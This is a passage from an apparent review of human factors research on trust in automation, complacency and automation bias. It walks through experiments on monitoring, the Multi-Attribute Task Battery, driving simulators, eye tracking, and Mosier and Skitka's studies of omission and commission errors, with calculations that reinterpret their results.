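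Disagreement is also a doubtful measure of monitoring. Someone who inspects every image carefully will not disagree when they find the screener right, and they may still fail to recognise a knife. Drzakowski points out that the image stayed on the screen while the screener worked, and participants had little else to do but look at it. By contrast, an operator in a cockpit or control room who trusts the automation can turn to another task.

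The study also used Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's questionnaire on the tendency to complacency. People with high scores trusted the screener more before the task, but scores had almost no correlation with either measure of monitoring. The questionnaire had low reliability (its items correlated poorly with one another), so this is weak evidence that the tendency does not affect monitoring.

### What eye movements add

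An eye tracker can record that a person looked at the automation even if they then agreed with it. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which people monitored an automated system. The researchers measured trust separately on Lee and See's three bases: performance, process and purpose. People with higher performance-based trust looked at the system monitoring task less often, but the other two kinds of trust showed no such correlation.

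Performance-based trust is the kind of trust closest to perceived competence, so this supports Muir and Moray's finding and makes it more specific. It also suggests why studies with a single trust score may find little relation between trust and monitoring. If an operator's score rises because they approve of the system's purpose, they may still monitor it as much as before.

Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, followed 75 people over three sessions. Participants performed a tracking task while monitoring another system with the help of signals that were 70% reliable. Over time, their performance-based trust rose and they looked at the monitoring task less. Sato and colleagues suggest that repeated experience can help people calibrate their trust. But participants may have looked less because they were tired or had learned where they could save effort, while trust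 happened to rise. Whether their trust became better calibrated depends on where it started, since rising trust in a signal that is wrong 30% of the time could equally be growing over-trust.

The pattern of looking may change as well as the amount. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, went back to earlier eye-movement data from the same line of research. Gaze transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict where a person will look next from where they are looking now. In its usual form,

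H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the share of looks at area i and pᵢⱼ is the chance that the next look goes from area i to area j. A person who goes round four displays in a fixed order has an entropy of zero. If the next look is equally likely to go to any of the other three, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

People with higher performance-based trust had more random eye movements. They may have stopped making regular rounds of checks, which would fit the idea that trust relaxes monitoring. However, random eye movements alone don't show that anyone missed anything. This was also a reanalysis, so it does not independently confirm the earlier correlation.

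Studies of drivers are less consistent. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, cite several that found a correlation between trust and monitoring and others that did not. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what counts as looking at the automation. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, a simulator study of 34 people, those with higher trust looked more at displays inside the car, especially the areas on a tablet. Drivers who look at these displays may be monitoring the automation by reading its status, or they may be looking at the tablet for some other reason and no longer watching the road.

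Gaze is therefore a risky substitute for asking people what they believe, because a researcher who infers trust from looking will misjudge many people if the two are only weakly correlated. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, reports that researchers commonly take frequent looks at the automation as a sign of low trust, but that attempts to infer trust from the location and pattern of eye movements have given inconsistent results.

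The link between trust and reliance more generally does seem to be weak. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of how closely people's trust in automation correlated with their dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. When experimenters raised the automation's reliability, ratings of trust rose twice as fast as dependence did. The review is not about monitoring alone, but it suggests that the most trusting person in a control room will not necessarily be the one who checks least.

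### Risk changes trust and monitoring together

Ebinger and colleagues recorded trust, gaze and takeovers together in a driving simulator. The car could steer and hold its speed by itself, and the 40 drivers were free to watch videos but remained responsible for safety. They first drove in sunshine with a highly reliable system. In the second drive, it rained heavily, visibility was poor and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers told drivers that half of their payment depended on how well the second drive went.

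Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale, and manual takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per drive. The share of drivers' gaze directed at the driving task rather than the video rose from about 58% to 73%. Like the harmless faults in the dairy, a slight swerve suggested that an accident was possible without causing one.

But the drivers had reasons other than lower trust to watch the road. Rain and the threat of losing money would make checking more worthwhile even for someone whose opinion of the car had not changed. Risk can therefore lower trust and increase monitoring without one affecting the other. All the drivers also did the low-risk drive first, but Ebinger and colleagues argue that practice would have raised trust in the second drive, which should have worked against their result.

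In a third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Trust dropped by about a third after the first failure, whether it came early or late in the drive. The researchers followed the recovery closely in the 20 drivers who had the early failures. Monitoring rose at once and then fell quickly, while trust was slower to recover. If monitoring depended only on trust, it should have stayed high until trust had returned. Drivers may watch a failure while it is happening and look away when the danger has passed, even though they still trust the car less than before. But with so few drivers, the study may also have missed a slower decline in monitoring, and Ebinger and colleagues leave the question open.

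### How monitoring can shape the rating

Trust and monitoring could be negatively correlated even if trust did not affect how much people checked the machine. People who check more also see more faults, and so may come to trust the machine less.

Suppose two operators oversee the same automation for 200 jobs. It gets 20 of them wrong, and a check catches an error 80% of the time. Out of habit, one operator checks 160 jobs at random and the other checks 40. On average, the first will find 12.8 errors and the second 3.2. If they count every job without a known error as a success, the first will estimate the automation's reliability at 93.6% and the second at 98.4%. Both estimates are too high, since the true figure is 90%. A researcher comparing their ratings with their checking would find that the operator with the higher opinion monitored less, even though the difference in checking caused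 the difference in opinion.

The difference disappears if the operators count only the jobs they checked, because both then find errors in 8% of those jobs and estimate the reliability at 92%. So the size of this effect depends on whether people treat unchecked work as correct, and a questionnaire that measures only perceived competence will not show whether they do.

Checking can also raise a rating. A sceptical operator who inspects a very good machine will see it succeed repeatedly, and may come to trust it more than a colleague who never checked. If checking raised some operators' ratings and lowered others', the correlation across the group could be near zero even though monitoring strongly influenced what everyone believed. This could partly explain why the driving studies disagree.

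Ebinger and colleagues treat the relationship as a loop, in which the perceived performance of the automation affects trust, trust affects reliance, and the driver then gains new experience of the automation. One rating and one measure of looking, taken over the same period, cannot separate these effects. Drzakowski measured trust before the task, so faults seen during the task could not have produced the rating. A third factor could still affect both trust and monitoring. For example, a person who dislikes the job might trust the machine more, in the hope that it will do the work, and also check it less.

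A better test is to change people's opinion of a machine without changing the machine. Drzakowski's training changed what participants heard about the screener, but the screener was also better in one condition than in the other. Jieun Lee cites a 2018 study in which Körber and colleagues varied how they introduced drivers to an automated driving system. Drivers whose introduction encouraged trust paid less attention than the other drivers. The study gives stronger evidence than a correlation would that belief can affect monitoring. However, an introduction that praises a car may also lead drivers to think the researchers expect them to relax.

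## Experiments that change how reliable the automation is

Researchers can change how reliable the automation is instead of what people hear about it. They might randomly assign people to automation that catches either 95% or 70% of faults. If the two groups then monitor differently by more than chance would explain, the automation's reliability caused the difference. A correlation between people's ratings of the automation and how often they check it can't establish this.

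When a change in the automation's reliability affects how people behave, perceived competence may not be the cause. Participants may misjudge how reliable the automation is. More reliable automation also leaves fewer failures to find, and people are worse at spotting rare targets whatever they think of the automation. Researchers can partly address these problems by asking participants how reliable the automation seems, or by recording where they look.

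### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Much of this research uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simulation of cockpit work that Comstock and Arnegard developed for NASA around 1990. Versions of it are still used, including to test military aviators. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a version in which participants do three jobs at once. They use a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target. They switch pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons while they drain at 800 gallons a minute. They also watch four engine gauges, whose pointers normally wobble around the middle of the scale. A malfunction shifts one pointer up or down.

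In experiments on complacency, automation usually monitors the gauges. When it detects a malfunction, a red light comes on and the automation corrects the problem within four seconds. When it misses one, the green "OK" light stays on, and the participant has ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press the right key. The gauge then resets, so a participant who missed the malfunction may never learn of it. Reliability in these experiments is the share of malfunctions that the automation detects.

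### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used the battery to test whether automation makes people complacent when its reliability stays constant. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person accepts a first impression without much thought and each repetition of the same experience reinforces it. On this theory, even mediocre automation could make people complacent if it performed consistently.

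*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives an earlier account of the main experiment. The 24 participants completed 12 ten-minute blocks over four sessions, with 16 malfunctions in each block. In the constant-reliability group, the automation always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half the participants and nine (56.25%) for the other half. In the varying-reliability group, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Both groups therefore averaged about 72% and differed only in how steady the automation was. The researchers turned off the automatic detection for the last two blocks.

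*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects further papers by the same team for the US Navy. The papers report that people whose automation had constant reliability detected only about 32% of the malfunctions it missed, although they had detected about 75% when watching the gauges without automation. People whose automation varied in reliability were detecting more than 80% after the fourth block. The two groups did not differ clearly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block.

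More surprisingly, detection of malfunctions did not differ significantly between the two levels of constant reliability. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions in 16 were apparently no better at catching them than people whose automation missed two. If operators monitor less when they think better of a machine, the group with the less reliable automation should have monitored more.

Participants with the less reliable automation may never have learned how poor it was. Someone who catches 32% of seven failures will see about 2.2 of them per block, alongside nine automatic corrections. From those cases, the automation appears to be right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 56%. By the same calculation, the better automation appears to be right 96% of the time, so a real gap of 31 percentage points looks like about 16. The comparison is also statistically weak. If the groups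 were of equal size, only six people had each level of constant reliability. In addition, a participant with the better automation could score only 0%, 50% or 100% in a block.

The instructions may also have lowered detection. The researchers told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges were automatic, but also to catch whatever the automation missed. Both groups received these instructions, so they cannot explain the difference between the groups, but they could help explain why detection was as low as 32%.

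In a newer experiment, such priorities affected responses to the gauges more than the automation did. For *When automation fails* (2025), Stasch and Mack had 48 people use an open version of the battery in which the tracking was fully automatic, automatic but failing half the time, or manual. Participants had to put tracking first in simulated storms and treat all the tasks equally in good weather. They responded correctly to an average of 4.7 gauge signals when tracking came first and 5.4 when it did not. The averages were 5.2 when tracking was reliably automatic and 4.8 when it was manual. Participants also received scores that rewarded them for following the priorities, so the effect is not due to instructions alone. Still, a person who neglects a gauge may be following the priorities they were given.

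In the 1993 paper's second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task. Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection was very efficient whether the automation's reliability was constant or varying. Constant reliability therefore hurt detection only when other work competed for people's attention, as the attentional account of complacency would predict.

The effect also appeared in experienced pilots and with a better-placed display. In a paper in Morrison's collection, eight experienced pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions when doing the task manually, but 55% of those the automation missed. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, and according to Prinzel, people using automation of constant reliability still monitored them poorly.

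### Whether belief and attention follow the setting

In *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) asked participants what they thought of the automation, which the earlier results don't show. They also used an eye tracker. Sixty-five students worked on the battery for 30 minutes. One group watched the gauges without an alarm, and four groups had alarms of differing reliability. The alarm only announced a malfunction, so participants had to find the gauge and reset it themselves. They knew that the alarm was imperfect but not how imperfect.

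| Alarm's reliability | Average perceived reliability | Malfunctions caught by person and alarm together | Alarm's misses caught by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | 73.2% | – |
| 68.75% | 66.8% | 90.7% | 70% |
| 75% | 72.4% | 92.5% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 80.1% | 93.3% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 87.1% | 95.8% | 33% |

The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that people dealt correctly with every alarm. For the best alarm, it is (95.83 − 93.75) ÷ 6.25. If people sometimes failed to respond to alarms, they must have caught more of the alarm's misses than the column shows.

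Perceived reliability followed actual reliability fairly well, rising by about 20 percentage points as actual reliability rose by 25, though people underrated the two best alarms by about seven points. People with the two best alarms looked at the gauges least, while those with the worst came to look at them about as much as people with no alarm. This extra watching hurt their tracking, which got worse over the session while everyone else's improved.

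Onnasch and colleagues found no significant difference in joint performance among the four alarm groups and concluded that people adapted very effectively. That is a fair reading of the third column, but the fourth suggests that people became much weaker backups as the alarm improved. However, the 33% comes from only 39 malfunctions that the alarm missed. Whether catching a third of them is too few depends on how much attention the other tasks deserved, as Moray's objection to counting missed faults implies.

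The eye movements are also evidence about how complacency develops. People with the best alarms looked at the gauges little from the start and continued to do so, while people with the worst alarm looked more as time passed. It seems that participants began by relying on the alarm and watched more closely only if it performed poorly. Bagheri and Jamieson's finding that monitoring became more efficient over time is consistent with this. If complacency had developed gradually, people would have looked at the gauges less over time, but half an hour may be too short for such a decline to appear.

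Bailey and Scerbo (2007), whose experiment Onnasch and colleagues describe, used longer sessions and more reliable automation, with reliability set at 87%, 98% and 99.7% in three sessions of about 100 minutes each. When the automation was more reliable, people detected fewer of its failures and took longer to respond to them. Extra experience with the system did not help. The level of reliability therefore seems to affect monitoring, despite the null result in the 1993 experiment, and the problem extends to levels closer to those of real equipment.

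Automation can improve detection even when people monitor it poorly. If the automation catches 87.5% of malfunctions and a person catches 32% of the rest, together they catch 91.5%, compared with about 75% for the person alone. At 56.25% reliability, together they catch only about 70%. On these numbers, the automation improves detection only if its reliability is above about 63%. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 22 studies and estimated this threshold at about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 75%.

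People's opinions can also differ when the average reliability is the same. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) used a simulated farm vehicle with an automatic collision-avoidance system, and either spread the system's errors over the whole session or put them in one half of it. Participants rated the system as less reliable, and trusted it less, when its errors were more recent. Setting reliability at 90% therefore doesn't ensure that all participants believe the automation is equally reliable. Patton and Wickens's review also showed that a change in belief doesn't always produce an equal change in behaviour.

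Detection also depends on how the automation fails. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor several automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A miss leaves the display looking normal, so the operator has no alert to check, as there would be with a false alarm. Participants also detected fewer failures when their workload was high.

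### After the first failure

Equipment at work may run for months without failing, so the failure that matters most is often the first. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied this case with an automated system that failed only once, and examined the effects of vigilance and task complexity. According to Onnasch and colleagues, people were again poor at detecting a miss by highly reliable automation. The design is realistic because nothing earlier in the session has warned the participant. But each participant provides only one result, caught or missed, so estimates of the detection rate are rough. For example, if six of 12 people caught the failure, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be 21% to 79%.

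People may be better prepared for an automation failure once they have experienced one, which is known as the first-failure effect. Prinzel describes an experiment by Thackray and Touchstone (1989) that suggests this effect. An aid for simulated air traffic control failed once early and once late in a two-hour session. Participants responded slowly to the first failure and faster to the second, although two hours of monitoring would normally make them less vigilant. The failures came in the same order for everyone, so practice at the task could also have made the second response faster.

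How long the change lasts is less clear. In Ebinger and colleagues' study, drivers' extra monitoring soon faded. Sanchez's finding about recent errors suggests that opinions of the automation also recover with time after a failure. But a failure may not undo a habit of poor monitoring. When Parasuraman and colleagues turned off the automatic detection for the last 20 minutes, people used to constant reliability detected more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than people used to varying reliability. These experiments are too short to show whether a failure would make an operator check more days later.

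### Confidence in one's own monitoring

People respond differently to constant reliability. Prinzel studied 30 people with little or no flying experience. Six had pilot certificates, 20 were working towards a private licence, and four had mainly used flight simulator software. They first did a 30-minute vigilance test and then rated their self-efficacy, meaning their confidence in their ability to do it. Prinzel split them at the median rating into a more confident and a less confident group, and the two groups had scored about equally on the test.

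A week later, the participants used the task battery with automation whose reliability was either constant at 87.5% or alternated between 56.25% and 87.5%. Prinzel scored monitoring on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The confident group averaged 0.89 and the less confident group 0.74. If nobody had pressed a key without cause, those scores would mean that the groups detected 78% and 48% of the automation's failures. Scores were lowest of all when less confident participants used automation with constant reliability.

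Participants could hand the tracking task to the automation when they were busy. Under high workload, 87% of the less confident group did so, compared with none of the confident group. The confident participants also rated the work as more demanding. Prinzel therefore calls self-efficacy a "double-edged sword", because it protected people from complacency but kept them from using help. Prinzel also reports that the less confident group did better under high workload, but doesn't break the monitoring scores down by workload.

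Prinzel expected less confident people to trust the automation more but did not measure trust, so we cannot tell from the study whether their opinion of the machine caused the difference. Prinzel also did not assign confidence at random, the way an experimenter can assign reliability, so people who feel sure of their monitoring may differ in other ways, such as being more conscientious or finding the tasks more interesting.

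### Failure training and temporary manual control

If people monitor poorly because they have never seen the automation fail, trainers could show them some failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried this with a simulated process plant and an aid that diagnosed faults. Trainees who had experienced the aid's failures checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not completely.

Exposing people to failures may not be enough, however. In the 1993 experiment, participants whose automation had constant but lower reliability missed most of its failures, even though seven occurred every ten minutes. In training, an instructor can make sure the trainee notices each failure, whereas in the battery an overlooked failure disappears after ten seconds. The effect of training may also fade if the automation then works well for months, because people give less weight to older errors.

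The other remedy is to hand the task back to the person for a while. In one experiment in Morrison's collection, 18 non-pilots worked through nine ten-minute blocks. During the first four, they detected about 35% of the malfunctions that the automation missed. One group then watched the gauges without automation for the fifth block. In a second group, only those who had been detecting fewer than 57% did this. A third group kept the automation throughout.

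When the automation was turned back on, the first two groups detected about 60% of its misses, roughly twice as many as the third. Giving a period of manual control only to people who were monitoring badly worked about as well as giving one to everyone. Experienced pilots also improved. The benefit shrank over the next 40 minutes, but in another experiment a second period of manual control kept detection above its original level for the rest of a two-hour test.

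It is not clear why ten minutes with the gauges improves monitoring. It gives people practice in spotting shifted pointers, breaks up a monotonous session and reminds them that the gauges matter. The researchers did not report what participants thought of the automation before and after, so the remedy may work without changing perceived competence.

Switching too often between manual and automatic control could harm performance. When tasks switched every ten minutes, the team found no loss of performance on the return to manual control. But in another experiment, where people or the computer could switch the tracking task several times in 20 minutes, a preliminary analysis linked more switches to worse performance. Performance seemed to suffer less when the person controlled the switching.

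Manual control also removes the automation's help. Suppose automation catches 14 of 16 malfunctions per block, and a person catches 75% by hand and 32% of the automation's misses. A manual block then lets about 2.6 more malfunctions through than an automated one. If the person afterwards catches 62% of the automation's misses instead of 32%, only 0.6 more malfunctions are caught per block. Making up for the manual block would therefore take more than four automated blocks, even if the improvement didn't fade. Designers could avoid most of this loss by leaving the automation running in the background to correct whatever the person misses.

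## Mosier and Skitka's experiments on missed events and wrong advice

In most experiments on reliability, the automation's only fault was missing malfunctions, but a decision aid can also give wrong advice. Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago studied both faults in the 1990s, in simulated flights with airline pilots and with students. They wanted to know how often people make omission and commission errors when other instruments show what is happening.

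### The false engine-fire warning

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick published a study of pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. Aviation Today, a trade publication, reports that the pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The pilots could make both kinds of error in these scenarios.

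In one scenario, the engine warning system displayed a false warning of an engine fire. During flight preparation, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

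These pilots apparently had a sensible opinion of the warning system but did not act on it. False memories may help explain why. When describing their decisions, pilots sometimes "remembered" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot who remembers other signs of fire will see no conflict between the shutdown and the rule. But the false memory may have formed only when the pilot had to explain the decision, in which case it did not cause the shutdown.

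The experimenters did not vary how competent pilots believed the automation to be, so the results cannot show that a high opinion of it caused the errors. A pilot may also obey a warning that they only half believe, because an engine fire can destroy the aircraft.

An error rate among pilots with automation also doesn't show how they would have done without it. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that made such a comparison. In that study, 75% of crews with equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

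### Holding people accountable

People often reason more carefully when they expect to justify their decisions to someone else. Mosier and her colleagues therefore varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this had no significant effect. When the researchers compared pilots after the experiment by how accountable the pilots said they felt, those who felt responsible for their performance and for how they used the automation had double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

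Feelings of accountability were not randomly assigned, so the pilots who reported them may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots who had checked thoroughly may also have been more willing to call themselves accountable afterwards. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an abstract on parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots, reports the same association in both groups.

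Assigned accountability worked better with students than with airline pilots. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Airline pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator for their flying, so being held accountable by an experimenter may have little further effect on them.

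Accountability increases what operators themselves lose from an error. By the rule for when a check is worthwhile, they can therefore check more even though they think as highly of the machine as before.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later experiment that varied both accountability and the aid's reliability. In a simulated combat task, 52 students had to tell friends from enemies. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among accountable students, who may have stopped following the less reliable aid when it was wrong.

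Reminding people of their responsibility may do less. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes hiring research in which emphasising that the final decision was the user's did not help. A person can accept that a decision is theirs without expecting anyone to ask how they reached it.

### The same flight with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's 1998 final report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without a monitoring aid. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights lasting 8 minutes and 20 seconds. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft lined up with a moving target, pressed a coloured button at each waypoint on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had the aid, which announced events and told them what to do.

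The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told students in the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways but that their other instruments were always accurate. When asked later, all of them remembered that the instruments were accurate.

The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figures for the 12 failures follow from Skitka's error counts and totals.

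| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Gave no announcement | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | About 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and one followed none.

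Skitka's report also gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%. This must be a mistake, because the group missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, which makes its accuracy 59%. The report probably printed the commission error rate there instead. Aviation Today's account of the published article gives rates of 41% for missed events and 65% for following wrong instructions, which match the averages.

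Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) write in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* that students without the aid outperformed those with it. This was true on the 12 events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events the students with the aid got about five more right. They gave 11.2 more correct responses on the routine events and 6.2 fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. They would have been better off without it only if an error on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on a routine one.

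Skitka points out that the aided students' overall accuracy almost exactly matched the aid's, which was 88%. But they were not just copying it, since they made about five mistakes when the aid was right and responded correctly to 5.6 of the 12 events on which it failed.

Both groups faced the same unannounced events, so the comparison is good evidence that having the aid made students miss more of them, but weaker evidence about why. Students without the aid had to respond to an event about every 40 seconds, whereas aided students faced an unannounced event only about every 11 minutes. The low-prevalence effect might therefore have made the aided students miss more even if they thought the aid was poor.

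They also don't seem to have put the attention they saved into flying. Their tracking was not significantly better than the other group's, although Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional account might lead one to expect an improvement. They also didn't find the experiment any easier or report making less effort.

### What the students thought of the aid

After the flights, the aided students estimated how often the aid had failed. On average, they thought it had announced about 81% of events and given correct instructions about 82% of the time, but the true figure was 94% for both. They underestimated the aid's reliability, so overestimation cannot explain the average result.

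The students' estimates were too low to have come from counting the failures they noticed. A student who noticed 3.6 unannounced events out of 100 would put the aid's reliability at about 96%. The estimates may have been lower because of the warning the students received at the start, or because failures are easier to remember than successes. Although the students thought the aid missed nearly one event in five, they missed 41% of the events it did not announce.

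An average can hide differences between people, so Skitka also correlated individual students' ratings with their errors.

| Rating after the task | Correlation with omission errors | Correlation with commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The aid made responses more accurate | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| The aid took over responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Estimated share of events the aid missed | −0.32 | −0.28 |
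| Estimated share of wrong instructions | −0.35 | −0.44 |

Students who estimated more failures made fewer errors. According to the text of the report, however, students who thought the aid most reliable were the least likely to make errors. Skitka calls the results "somewhat contradictory". The contradiction goes away if one reads the last two rows as estimates of failure, as the table labels them. All four rows then show that students who thought better of the aid made more errors.

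The correlations for reliability are modest, however. Neither of the two correlations with missed events was statistically significant, and the largest correlation, −0.44, accounts for only about 19% of the variation in commission errors.

The errors may also have shaped the estimates, because students who caught more of the aid's failures knew of more failures. This alone would produce negative correlations. Asking for the estimates halfway through and then counting errors in the second half would have been a better test.

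The larger correlations have a similar problem. A student who relied on the aid to monitor could truthfully say afterwards that it had taken over responsibility, so that rating might describe the behaviour instead of explaining it. Students who believed the aid improved accuracy were also partly comparing it with themselves. Someone who thinks the aid is right 80% of the time may still welcome it if they expect to do worse alone.

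Aviation Today summarises several explanations that Skitka and her colleagues offered for the errors. People prefer to save mental effort, and they work less hard when they share a job, apparently even with a computer. The last explanation, and the only one that requires a high opinion of the machine, is that people tend to obey authority, and may see the computer as one because they think it is smarter than they are.

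### Crews, training and prompts to verify

Skitka next tested possible remedies on 144 students, who flew the simulation either alone or in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons while the other helped to monitor and worked through multiplication problems. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Students missed an average of 1.85 unannounced events, or 31%, and having a partner made no significant difference. If two people watched independently and each missed 31%, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Partners in a crew may not watch independently, because each may leave some of the watching to the other. The second student also had sums to do, so the experiment doesn't show whether a partner who only monitored would help.

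For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. It had no effect on either kind of error. Because the prompt appeared whether the instruction was right or wrong, it didn't help crews tell when a check was worth making. Approval prompts for AI agents have the same problem.

Training somewhat reduced commission errors. Students who were told only that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those who were told that they must check followed 3.31, which Skitka does not count as an improvement. A third group was also told to check, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. They followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group but still 43% of the wrong instructions.

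None of the training reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the version of the study published in 2000. One possible reason is that when the aid gives an instruction, a student who remembers the training knows when to check and has only one gauge or waypoint to look at. To catch an unannounced event, the student must keep looking at everything.

All three groups knew that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. The successful training mostly added information about people's mistakes, so it may have worked without lowering anyone's opinion of the aid. Skitka does not report what each group thought of the aid.

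### When people know the percentages

Commission errors could happen because people don't look at the other instruments, or because they look and believe the computer anyway. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. Each question stated how often each source was right, which came closer to manipulating perceived competence than the flight experiments did.

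In the first scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke in a twin-engine aircraft. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Each student decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem. Across these versions, the computer and the gauges were each right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time (the report sometimes gives the highest level as 99%), and the nearest airport was close or far.

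Suppose that exactly one engine is failing and the two sources make errors independently. If the computer is right with probability a and the gauges with probability g, then once they disagree, the chance that the computer is right is

a(1 − g) ÷ [a(1 − g) + g(1 − a)]

When a computer that is right 90% of the time disagrees with gauges that are right 80% of the time, the computer is right in 69% of cases. It is always best to follow the more reliable source, and most students did. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01.

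Individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka takes as a sign that some people systematically prefer gauges and others prefer computers. But these preferences may have been slight. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices, so a student who always chose the more reliable source, and chose the computer in every tie, would follow the computer 12 times and score +0.33.

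When the students had to choose between two pieces of evidence, they responded to what they knew about the computer's competence. But the scenarios could not show whether that knowledge affects monitoring, because the students had all the readings in front of them. Skitka concludes that the commission errors in the simulated flights came from a failure to check. This is plausible, but someone busy in a simulator might discount a gauge they would take seriously in a questionnaire.

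By the same formula, when g is 1, a computer that contradicts the gauges has no chance of being right, however reliable it usually is. Students in the flight experiments who knew that their gauges were always accurate therefore had no reason to follow the aid once they had taken in a contradictory reading. A high opinion of the aid could sensibly affect only whether they looked at the gauges.

Two more scenarios suggested a different cause of commission errors. In one, 69 students decided whether to stop a car that might have no oil pressure. In the other, 61 students decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. Some students saw the computer call for action while the gauges showed nothing wrong. Others saw the gauges show a problem while the computer did not call for action.

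Students tended to side with whichever source called for action, and they showed no overall preference for the computer in either scenario. In the reactor scenario, they followed the source calling for action in about 68% of choices, and the tendency was stronger when doing nothing might release radiation. In the car scenario, they showed this tendency when stopping was safe but not when the car was in a dangerous part of town.

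In the flight simulations, the aid always recommended an action, while the gauges generally indicated that no action, or a different one, was needed. Some students may have pressed the button just in case. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning may also have felt they had to act. Commission errors therefore aren't a direct measure of how highly people rate an aid.

### Three routes to following wrong advice

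Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), researchers in Berlin, later recorded which readings people looked at before they accepted wrong advice. Their study, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which an aid diagnosed faults as they occurred. Each relevant reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, so the computer logged exactly what they checked.

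In the first experiment, 42 engineering students had one of three versions of the aid and 14 had none. The simplest version only diagnosed faults, the second also recommended actions, and the third carried them out once the student agreed. After the students had trained for a day, the researchers warned them to check the diagnoses because the aid was not perfect. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly before getting one wrong.

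Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the versions. Seven of the 18 had not opened every reading they needed, while the other 11 had opened them all. Among the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

When the aid failed, students who rejected its wrong diagnosis spent more time on each reading than before, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace. The two groups had not differed while the aid was working properly. The extra time may have helped the students who slowed down understand the readings, or they may have slowed down because they had already noticed something odd.

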